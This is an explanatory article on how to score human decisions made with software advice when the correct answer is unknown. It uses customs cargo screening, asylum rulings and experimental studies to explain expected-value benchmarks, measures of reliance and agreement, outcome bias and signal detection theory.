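# Scoring human decisions made with automated advice when the correct choice is unknown

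## What it means for a decision to have no known correct answer

Many organisations give their staff software that examines a case and suggests an answer, but leave the final decision to a person. For example, judges see predictions of re-arrest before they rule on bail, and customs officers see risk scores for cargo. The obvious way to evaluate these decisions is to count how many match the correct answer. That requires ground truth, a trusted record of which answer was correct in each case, and much of this work has no such record. Methods for scoring decisions without ground truth come mostly from statistical decision theory, the study of which choice is best when the facts are uncertain, and partly from older practices such as asking a panel of experts.

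In every setting, a person sees a case, receives a suggestion from software (from here on, the system) and decides, and an evaluator later tries to score that decision. *Supply Chain Security* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how this works for sea cargo, when about 13.4 million containers a year reached American ports. The system adds up the weights of the rules that a shipment triggers, such as a possible match with a known terrorist or a missing address, and classes the total as low, medium or high risk. Officers must review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and must hold the high-risk ones for examination unless further research resolves the concern. At the six units GAO visited, officers treated the score as a starting point. They looked up companies on the web and people in visa records, and sometimes departed from the system,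 for example by tracing a medium score to a clerical error or picking out a low-risk shipment for examination. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security*, with data to September 2024, describes much the same routine.

An evaluator reviewing the decision later has the risk score and the officer's choice, but may lack the officer's private information, meaning whatever the officer knew about the shipment that neither the system nor the evaluator has on record. If nobody opened the container, the evaluator also does not know what was in it.

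### The terms

A payoff is a number that measures how good or bad a choice is in a given state of the world. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who sees a system's prediction and decides whether to book a flight. The state of the world is whether the flight will be late. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1.00 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late.

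The two mistakes in that example differ in seriousness, as mistakes in real decisions usually do. *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections* (Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie, 2025) cites an appeal court ruling under which wrongly disbelieving an honest claimant is a graver error than believing a dishonest one. That ranks the two errors, but a payoff for scoring an adjudicator's decisions would also have to specify how much graver the first one is.

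Expected value is the average payoff of a choice, with each possible state weighted by its probability, so it can be calculated without knowing which state occurred. Suppose the flight has a 20% chance of being late. Booking is then worth 0.8 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 dollars on average, and not booking is worth −0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = −0.24, so the traveller should book. At a 50% chance of delay, booking is worth −0.25 and not booking is worth 0.15, so the traveller should not book. Booking has the higher expected value when the chance of delay is below about 36%.

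The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition, and it can be very low. *Comparing Decison Support Tools for Cargo Screening Processes* (2013) cites a UK Border Agency estimate that roughly 0.4% of the 900,000 or so lorries that passed the border at Calais between April 2007 and April 2008 carried hidden people (some 3,600 lorries). If the agency counted only the lorries in which searchers found someone, the true rate was higher. Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the system's suggestion is correct, and high accuracy is easy to achieve when the base rate is low. A system that classified every lorry at Calais as carrying no hidden people would have been right about 99.6% of the time without finding anyone.

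An evaluator can interpret a raw score by comparing it with a baseline and a benchmark. A baseline is the score of a simple fixed policy, such as always or never following the system. A benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines both exactly for experiments in which participants answer once alone and once with advice. Its baseline is the higher of the scores from always keeping the person's own answer and always taking the system's. Its ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, then picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. If people alone are right in 70% of cases and the system in 80%, the baseline is 80%, and the benchmark is higher only if something in the cases shows when the person's answer has the higher expected payoff.

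A benchmark is fair only if people could in principle have reached it, and much of the research does not meet this condition. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on decisions with AI advice. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best choice. In only 7 did the researchers judge the answers by the same payoffs they had used to reward them. If researchers don't tell participants what a late flight costs, for example, each participant has to guess, and differences in their answers then reflect those guesses as much as differences in skill.

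### Gaps that better records could fill

The correct answer to a decision can be unknown for several unrelated reasons. The reason matters to an evaluator because perfect record-keeping would solve the problem in some cases but not in others.

The simplest reason a decision has no known correct answer is that nobody records the outcome. An official who refuses an asylum claim is in effect predicting that the claimant can go home safely. Forced Migration Review, a magazine on displacement, reports that states and international organisations do not systematically collect information on what happens to refused claimants after their forced return. It also cites a 2011 European Commission study in which 13% of the participating EU states tracked what happened after deportation. *Breaking new ground*, from the intergovernmental migration policy centre ICMPD, finds that most national monitoring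 bodies stop tracking people once they have returned. The UK Border Agency said in 2008 that the best protection was to avoid returning anyone at real risk, and that it did not routinely monitor people afterwards. As a defence of its decisions, this is circular, because monitoring is how the agency would find out whether it had returned anyone at real risk.

Past decisions are a poor substitute for the missing outcomes. Hertz, Hamilton Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen argue in *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that asylum has no ground truth against which to test an AI system, because results depend so heavily on who decides the case. Following up on applicants after their return would fill much of the gap, but slowly. Persecution may come years later, in which case the follow-up would hardly help an evaluator who has to report this year.

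In other settings, the record covers only one of the choices. An insurer learns whether a claim was fraudulent only by investigating it, and insurers typically investigate only the claims that a model rates most suspicious. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, argue that this selection can distort what the insurer learns about fraud, and propose making it partly random. Data can help here because a claim is either honest or fraudulent before anyone investigates it.

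A proxy is something recorded that stands in for what people care about, and American container screening depends on one. Customs managers rate their system by the share of shipments with a threat that it marked high risk, and the share without a threat that it also marked high risk. But as of 2012, according to GAO, no one had ever found a true national security threat in a container. The agency therefore had to count something else as a threat, and its officials accepted that the figures might not reflect how well the system identifies real ones. They had set up working groups to redefine "national security" for these measures.

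*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) collects other cases in which a proxy stands in for the real target: re-arrest for reoffending, the cost of a patient's care for medical need, and a manager's review for job performance. The paper recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry you. With re-arrest, one worry is that the police do not catch everyone who reoffends. Better data narrows this kind of gap but does not close it. An evaluator can record several proxies and check whether a model trained on one also predicts the rest, but nobody can directly test the link between a proxy and the real target, because the target never appears in the data.

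### Gaps that no record would fill

Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to learn whether it was correct. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient and the patient dies, the death does not show whether the patient would have woken. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 people who had suffered cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, limits on treatment or another fatal complication made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered under continued care. An insurer can later investigate a claim it had let pass, but no one can go back and continue these patients' treatment.

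Even a complete record of outcomes may not show whether a decision was correct, because outcomes depend partly on chance. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking one is the correct decision if it had the higher expected payoff given the forecast, even if the day stayed dry. The same applies to the traveller who books a flight with a 20% chance of delay and then waits three hours at the gate. The airline's records show the delay, but the booking was still the better choice. More detailed forecasts would help future travellers, but they would not change the information this one had when booking.

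Experts may also disagree about the answer. Specialists diagnose some blood diseases by counting cell types in bone marrow under a microscope, and they classify the cells differently often enough to change the diagnosis for a meaningful share of patients, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). If a system matches such labels 94% of the time, we still don't know how often it is right about the patient. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which hides the disagreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that an image that 6 of 10 experts call positive gets the same label as one on which all 10 agree.

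How far data can help resolve a disagreement depends on what caused the disagreement. Sometimes the cause is haste. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, suggest that senior recruiters with unlimited time could assess a pool of candidates in depth, and their verdicts could then serve as the standard for colleagues who work under pressure. That is expensive but possible. But if careful experts with plenty of time still split six to four, a larger panel will only measure the split more precisely.

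People can agree on every fact and still want different things. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started a programme on battlefield triage on the premise that two experienced leaders may choose differently in the same situation. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) adds that a commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next, so no fixed set of values will suit every scenario. These decisions lack a statement of aims, which only the people concerned can supply.

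Finally, there may be too many options for anyone to find the best one. A chess player in the middle of a game might have 30 legal moves, and the opponent 30 replies to each. Looking ahead four moves by each side gives about 650 billion sequences, and the game may go on for another forty moves. Chess involves no luck and no dispute about aims, and every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, so a correct answer exists. But nobody can compute it except in endings with a handful of pieces. More computing power helps, while more records of past games help only indirectly.

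A single decision can have several of these problems at once. An asylum refusal has no recorded outcome, adjudicators disagree about it, and how serious each mistake would be is a matter of judgement. Following up with refused applicants after their return would address the missing outcome, but not the disagreement or the question of how serious each mistake is.

### The container example

One invented case will carry the calculations from here on. An officer at a port decides, container by container, whether to open it or let it through. Of all the containers that arrive, 5% hold contraband; this is the base rate. Before the officer decides, a system either flags the container or stays silent. It flags 85% of the containers that hold contraband and 10% of the clean ones. Opening a container costs 1 unit, whatever is inside. Letting contraband through costs 3. The payoffs are therefore:

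| | Contraband inside | No contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Officer opens the container | −1 | −1 |
| Officer lets it through | −3 | 0 |

The example is simpler than a real port. It assumes that an officer who opens a container always finds what is there, and that all contraband is equally bad. It also initially gives the officer no private information, although the American officers who check importers on the web have some. The 5% is much higher than the 0.4% at Calais.

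In the example, as at a real port, each container either holds contraband or does not, but officers find out which only for the containers they open. The port could still estimate the three percentages by opening a random sample of containers, flagged or not, and recording which ones hold contraband. In 2006 a consulting firm gave American customs a similar method, which compares the system's performance with that of randomly chosen examinations. By opening a few hundred containers, officers can learn a good deal about the hundreds of thousands that stay shut, as long as they don't pick the ones they open for looking suspicious.

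Suppose the system flags a container, the officer lets it through, and nobody ever learns what was in it. An evaluator can still score the decision using probabilities and payoffs, a judge, or the officer's other choices. The evaluator can work out how often flagged containers hold contraband, weigh that against the harm from each kind of mistake, and say whether letting this one through was a good choice given what the officer knew. Without reliable percentages, the evaluator could show the same paperwork to experienced officers and ask what they would have done, or look at how this officer treated other containers with the same flag and similar papers.

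## Why results and agreement with the advice are poor measures

Evaluators usually start by scoring decisions on results (whether things turned out well) and agreement (how often the person followed the system's advice). Both are easy to count, at least for some cases, but both can rank a careless decision-maker above a careful one.

### Judging decisions by their results

Suppose the traveller from the previous section always books, a second traveller never does, and both face flights with a 20% chance of delay. Booking is the better choice by an average of 44 cents per flight. If an evaluator compares one flight of each, the second traveller still comes out ahead 36% of the time. With ten flights each, that falls to about 4%. An evaluator with enough results can therefore rank the two correctly, but the number needed depends on how close the choices are in value. At a 35% chance of delay,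 booking is better by only 2 cents, and the travellers would need more than 6,000 flights each for their results to be equally reliable.

In practice, people draw conclusions from a single result. The standard evidence is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). Outcome bias means letting the result affect your rating of a decision when you already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the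 man had died. Every student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew things that weren't in the description. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles in their third experiment. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the gambler had no extra information. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200, a choice they rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

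In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked participants whether the outcome should count. Those who answered no still showed a small bias in their ratings of decision quality, 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. This suggests that the bias doesn't arise only because people understand "a bad decision" to mean one that ended badly.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the decision to operate at 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only a few dozen thought outcomes should not count, and they showed the bias too (1.71 against 0.96). When asked whether one should take the outcome into account, participants tended to say yes, averaging above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas seven of the eight students asked in Baron and Hershey's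 first experiment said no. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers believe results should be ignored, so it is safer to keep the result out of the file they read.

Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence. If the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect there were warning signs. People also learn about probabilities from results. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns how many are red, and port inspectors who open containers at random learn how common contraband is. In both cases, the result gives the evaluator missing information. Once the evaluator has that information, the result adds nothing to the score of that one decision.

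Results can also mislead when they are recorded for only one of the choices. At the port, the record counts every clean container an officer opens as wasted effort, but it usually omits the contraband the officer lets through. An evaluator who counts the recorded results will favour officers who open few containers.

The alternative is to score the choices themselves. Researchers tried this with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which an operator directs a team of robots. Software that supports an operator during a mission needs a measure of decision quality before there is any result, so it can't rely on mission success, even though earlier work had linked success to good decisions. The researchers varied the uncertainty of the environment and the operator's knowledge of the opponent's strategy, in all combinations. They measured how well the mission went and, separately,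 how good the decisions were, judging the decisions by the tactics the operator assigned to the robots. They also looked at how many new orders the operator gave mid-mission and whether those orders were appropriate.

With two separate scores, an operator who chose good tactics but lost to a lucky opponent can still get credit for the tactics. But someone has to judge which tactics were good, given what the operator knew at the time. Most of the methods in the later sections are attempts to make that kind of judgment.

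### Was the advice right, or was it the better bet?

Research on how people use advice also confuses decisions with results. Many researchers call a person's reliance on a system appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and raises two objections. First, nobody can apply the definition until the result is known. Seeing the best doctor in the world could turn out to have been inappropriate if the treatment failed. Second, it can grade identical decisions differently. Suppose a bank receives two loan applications with exactly the same details, and the system predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who followed the system both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once.

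Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded reliance", in which following the advice is appropriate if one should expect the system to do better than the person. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the system is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, taking the advice is appropriate, even in the one case in 100,000 where the system is wrong.

This definition suits decisions without ground truth, because it doesn't require the correct answer to the case at hand. It does require an expectation, and the expectation has to come from somewhere. Fok and Weld list several possible bases:

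- Past accuracy. If the system has been right more often than the person, the person follows it every time. The pair can then never do better than the system alone.
- Features of the case. Experienced photographers know that automatic exposure misjudges snow, so they override it in snowy landscapes.
- The suggestion itself. If a system rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its alarms and scrutinise only the cases it clears.
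- The system's explanation. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps unless it lets the person check the answer, as when a system draws the path through a maze.

The first three depend on earlier cases in which somebody found out the answer. Strategy-graded reliance is also based only on who is more likely to be right, not on how serious each mistake would be. By that standard, officers at Calais should have deferred to a system that classified every lorry as carrying no hidden people.

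Even perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people recognise every correct suggestion. They accept those and answer the remaining 90% of cases themselves. Their final accuracy is therefore:

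- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Avery and Blake both accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so they score almost the same under the outcome-graded definition. Even some of their mistakes count as appropriate reliance. In 18% of Avery's cases and 45% of Blake's, the system and the person are both wrong, but the case counts because the person rejected a wrong suggestion (and almost certainly picked a different wrong answer). The strategy-graded definition doesn't separate them either, because both people follow the system exactly when it is more likely than they are to be right. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should measure overall performance instead, which is good advice but requires knowing the correct answers.

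### Five ways to count agreement

An evaluator can measure agreement with the advice without knowing the correct answers. Suppose the officer at the port writes down a first answer for each of 100 containers, sees whether the system has flagged it, and then makes a final decision. A flag is a suggestion to open the container, and no flag is a suggestion to let it through. The system flags 14 containers. The officer's first answer differs from the system's suggestion for 20 of the 100. The officer switches to the system's answer for 12 of those 20 and keeps the first answer for the other 8. The officer also keeps the 80 first answers that already matched the suggestion.

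| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of all final decisions that match the suggestion | (80 + 12) / 100 = 92% |
| Switching rate | Share of all decisions in which the person changes the first answer to the suggested one | 12 / 100 = 12% |
| Reliance level | Share of initial disagreements in which the person takes the suggestion | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Override rate | Share of all suggestions that the final decision goes against | 8 / 100 = 8% |

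The fifth measure, weight of advice, applies to numerical answers. It is the change in the person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and their first estimate. If the officer first puts the chance of contraband at 10%, the system puts it at 40%, and the officer settles on 25%, the weight of advice is (25 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice.

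The names of these rates are not standard, so a published rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Some researchers calculate the switching rate by dividing switches by initial disagreements, so this officer's rate could be 12% or 60%. An organisation might also count only the flags that its staff override. If 5 of the 8 overrides were flagged containers that the officer let through, the override rate for flags is 5 / 14, or 36%.

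Three of the five measures also require an answer given before the person sees the advice. Researchers can ask for one, but the American customs officers in GAO's report started from the risk score, so they had no earlier answer to record. In a workplace like that, researchers can calculate only the agreement and override rates.

### Why the same rate can hide opposite decisions

Suppose an evaluator could look inside the 20 containers about which the officer and the system first disagreed, and found that the system was right about 12 and the officer about 8. An officer who switched for exactly those 12 would be right about all 20. A colleague who also switched 12 times, but for the 8 containers where the system was wrong and only 4 where it was right, would be right about 4 of the 20. Both would have an agreement rate of 92%, a switching rate of 12%, a reliance level of 60% and an override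 rate of 8%.

Most people fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *r* be the reliance level and *q* the share of initial disagreements in which the system is right. If there are two possible answers and the person can't tell good advice from bad, the share of disagreements that end with the right answer is

*r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*).

Suppose the officer and the system both decide by tossing a fair coin. Then *q* is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 for every value of *r*, so it makes no difference how often the officer follows the system. If *q* is 0.6, as in the example, the result rises from 0.4 for someone who never switches to 0.6 for someone who always does. The best weight to give advice therefore depends on *q*, which none of the five measures includes.

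*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting re-arrest. In 21% of all cases, the system gave correct advice that contradicted the person's own judgment, and people adopted it 34% of the time. In another 13%, the contradicting advice was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These figures imply an overall reliance level of about 29%, a single rate that doesn't separate following correct advice from following wrong advice.

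The 29% acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether people were right to reject the rest of the advice that contradicted them. For every 100 cases, the advice corrected about 7 mistakes and caused between 2 and 3. If the same people had accepted 29% of contradicting advice at random, it would have corrected 6 mistakes and caused nearly 4, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But if they had switched every time, it would have corrected 21 and caused 13, a larger net gain. Using a statistical model, Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on the advice too little and were also not good enough at telling when to follow it. These two problems need different remedies, and a later section explains how to split losses by cause. To find either problem, the researchers had to know which advice was correct.

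### An assistant that was always wrong

Agreement would be a better measure if people noticed bad advice and came to agree more with the systems that gave better advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

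In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% sided with a model that had been right every time, 80% with one that had been right half the time, and 61% with one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, which was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

For the third experiment, the researchers assigned 420 people at random to receive feedback or not, and made the last question much harder to win. It was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who agreed with the adviser on it made a mistake. Among those who had conversations, the results on the last question were:

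| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% agreed | 21% agreed |
| Without feedback | 38% agreed | 48% agreed |

Participants didn't distinguish the bad adviser from the good one. The difference in the bottom row is within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that they preferred the bad one.

Most advice systems, such as one that flags a container, don't give arguments for their advice. The third experiment tested a similar case by showing some participants only a one-line hint with the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, 25% followed the hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed the hint from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, but it gave everyone feedback, so it doesn't apply to decisions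 whose correct answers never become known.

The result surprised Jones and colleagues, because two earlier studies of human advice had found that people can learn an adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses are wildly off. A choice between two answers offers fewer clues of that kind. Participants could still partly tell true advice from false. On the first question of the second experiment, when the adviser had no track record yet, it persuaded 88% of those who disagreed if it argued for the truth and 54% if it argued for a falsehood. Across all four experiments, the advantage of arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident in their first answer, and about 1 point when they were 50% confident. People who knew something about the question could resist a false argument to some extent. Those who didn't know, who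 most need advice, were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth.

In the second experiment, about nine in ten participants in each group accepted the advice. An evaluator who knew only these acceptance rates, and not the correct choices, could not have told which group had the adviser that was always wrong.

### What researchers measure instead

Researchers have mostly responded with measures that depend on knowing the correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on advice appropriately and counted the measures used in each.

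| Measure | Experiments that used it | Needs ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | Yes |
| Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) | 13 | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Yes |
| Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) | 8 | Yes |
| Agreement rate | 8 | No |
| Switching rate | 8 | No |
| Accuracy where person and system first disagreed | 5 | Yes |
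| Weight of advice | 1 | No |

Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice when they received it. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right kept their answer when they received wrong advice. The 34% and 80% from the ten datasets are rates of this kind.

Going by the measures listed in the review, all 22 experiments used at least one that needs ground truth. This is partly because Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, on the grounds that agreement and switching describe behaviour without showing whether it was appropriate. That is a fair reason, but an evaluator without ground truth could not use most of the measures in the review. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers have mostly studied tasks with fixed answers, and that text from generative AI often has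 no fixed answer to check against.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, raise the same problem for people who consult language models about life choices, creative work or ethical questions. Over-reliance is harder to detect in these areas because they have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, and Ibrahim et al. argue that it may also matter more there.

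### What agreement rates can still show

A defender of agreement rates could reply that they were meant to describe what people do, not to measure quality. An organisation has good reasons to want that information. If the law or its own rules require a person to make the final decision, it should find out whether its staff are deciding anything or just rubber-stamping (approving the system's suggestions without examining the case). An officer who agrees with the system 92% of the time certainly looks as if they might be rubber-stamping.

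This is a reasonable use, but the agreement rate has to be read alongside other figures, starting with how often staff and the system would have agreed without the advice. The officer in the example already agreed with the system on 80 of the 100 containers before seeing any advice, so the advice accounts for only 12 of the 92 percentage points. An officer who let every container through without looking at the system would agree with it 86% of the time, because it doesn't flag 86 of the containers. High agreement is almost automatic when the condition is rare. If staff can't record an answer before seeing the advice, the organisation could have some of them handle a sample of cases without the system and compare the agreement rates.

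The evaluator also needs some cases in which the suggestion is known to be wrong. A port could hide test items in a few containers and set the system not to flag them. If an officer accepts 92% of ordinary suggestions and 90% of the planted wrong ones, the officer is hardly checking. If the officer accepts only 40% of the planted ones, the officer is checking, and the 92% is not a concern. The planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes, though, or they will only show that officers can spot obvious ones. Establishing the correct answer for a few cases is often feasible even when doing so for all of them isn't.

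Records of how people reached their decisions can also help. The customs officers in GAO's report, for example, looked up companies on the web before deciding about a shipment. If a log shows that an officer approved a suggestion without opening the file, the officer rubber-stamped it, whether or not the suggestion was right.

Even then, the evaluator has shown only that the officer isn't examining the cases. If the system is right far more often than the officer, and the officer can't tell from the paperwork when it is wrong, accepting every suggestion may be the best policy. That depends on the system's accuracy, the base rate and the payoffs.

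## The expected-value benchmark and the system's accuracy

Whether an officer should act on a flag depends on how likely a flagged container is to hold contraband and how bad each kind of mistake is. An evaluator who knows both can work out the better choice without opening the container. Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance also uses the expected result instead of the actual one, but it doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is.

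Hullman and colleagues set out the method for experiments on advice. In practice it takes four steps:

1. Turn the system's suggestion into a probability for each possible state of the world.
2. For each choice, multiply the payoff in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results.
3. Pick the choice with the highest expected value. This is the benchmark.
4. Subtract the expected value of the person's actual choice from the benchmark. The difference is the expected loss, which is zero if the person chose best.

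### From a flag to a probability

The first step is where evaluators most easily go wrong. The probability they need is the predictive value, the probability that a particular suggestion is correct, given that the system made it. The figure they usually have is the accuracy. In the container example, 10,000 containers would divide as follows:

| | Contraband | No contraband | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
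| Flagged | 425 | 950 | 1,375 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 8,550 | 8,625 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The system is right about 425 + 8,550 = 8,975 containers, so its accuracy is about 90%. But only 31% of the containers it flags (425 of 1,375) hold contraband. Most of its correct suggestions are about clean containers that it didn't flag, and those don't count toward the 31%.

Letting a flagged container through therefore gives an expected loss of 0.31 × 3 = 0.93, and opening it gives a loss of 1. The officer should let it through, though the difference is only 0.07. If the system doesn't flag a container, the chance of contraband is 0.9%, so letting it through gives an expected loss of about 0.03, and opening it still gives a loss of 1.

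Now suppose the evaluator takes the 90% accuracy as the chance that a flagged container holds contraband. The expected loss from letting it through then appears to be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. An officer who let it through appears to have given up 1.7 units, so the evaluator marks a sound choice as a serious error.

Even experts confuse the share of cancers a test detects with the chance that someone who tests positive has cancer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Because 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for that figure often answer 80%.

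*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter form of the rule for radiologists, who should act if the odds that the condition is present exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. For the officer, opening a clean container loses 1 unit, and letting contraband through loses 2 units more than opening the container would have. The officer should open a container when the odds of contraband are above 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. For a flagged container the odds are 425 to 950, or about 0.9 to 2, just below that threshold.

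The two options are so close in expected loss that small changes can reverse the answer. If 5.6% of containers held contraband instead of 5%, or if the loss from a miss were 3.24 instead of 3, opening a flagged container would be as good as letting it through. But near this break-even point, the wrong choice adds little expected loss. At a base rate of 6%, opening is better by less than 0.06. This is a good reason to score people by expected loss rather than by the share of their choices that match the benchmark, because a wrong choice in a near-tie then barely affects the score.

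Over 100 containers, an officer who opens all 14 flagged ones and nothing else has an expected loss of 14 × 0.073 = 1.0. The expected loss is 1.9 for an officer who lets the flagged ones through but opens 2 others at random, and zero for one who lets everything through.

Per 1,000 containers, following every flag leads to a loss of 160 units, while never opening any leads to a loss of 150. An officer with no other information should therefore ignore the system, even though it is 90% accurate. Real officers do have other information, so the system may still be useful to them.

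### Adding the person's own evidence

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical model of yes-or-no judgments based on unclear evidence. In a hypothetical training exercise, an inspector looks at X-ray images of bags. Half of the bags contain a weapon, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each image gives the inspector some level of suspicion, which averages 0 for harmless bags and 1 for bags with a weapon, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well someone can tell the two groups apart, and here it is 1. Working alone, the inspector does best by reporting a weapon when suspicion is above 0.5, which gives the right answer for 69% of bags.

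Now add a system that is right about 85% of bags of each kind. The inspector should demand less evidence after a warning and more after an all-clear. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement hosted by the American Psychological Association, gives the formulas. If *p* is the probability of a weapon given the system's suggestion, the best cutoff differs from the midpoint by

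ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / d′.

After a warning, *p* is 0.85, so the shift is ln(0.15 / 0.85) / 1 = −1.73 and the inspector should report a weapon whenever suspicion is above −1.23. After an all-clear, the cutoff rises by the same amount, to 2.23. The inspector then detects a weapon with probability

0.85 × Φ(0.5 + 1.73) + 0.15 × Φ(0.5 − 1.73) = 0.85 × 0.987 + 0.15 × 0.108 = 0.855,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. Harmless bags give the same figure, so the best possible score is 85.5%, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.12.

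This is only half a percentage point better than following the system every time. The ideal inspector overrides it for fewer than 3% of bags and is right in about 60% of those overrides. Perfect use of the system here would produce an agreement rate of 97%, which could look like rubber-stamping.

The supplement's formulas assume that the two mistakes are equally costly. For unequal costs, you multiply (1 − *p*) / *p* by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which is ½ at the port. Suppose the officer can also tell contraband from clean containers with a d′ of 1, using evidence that is independent of the system's. The lowest achievable costs are:

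| What the officer uses | Cost per 1,000 containers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 150 |
| The system's flag alone | 150 |
| The officer's own evidence alone | 149 |
| Both | 120 |

Contraband is so rare that the flag alone never justifies opening a container and the officer's suspicion alone almost never does, but the two together often do. The officer should now open about 39% of the flagged containers, those that also look suspicious, and almost none of the unflagged ones.

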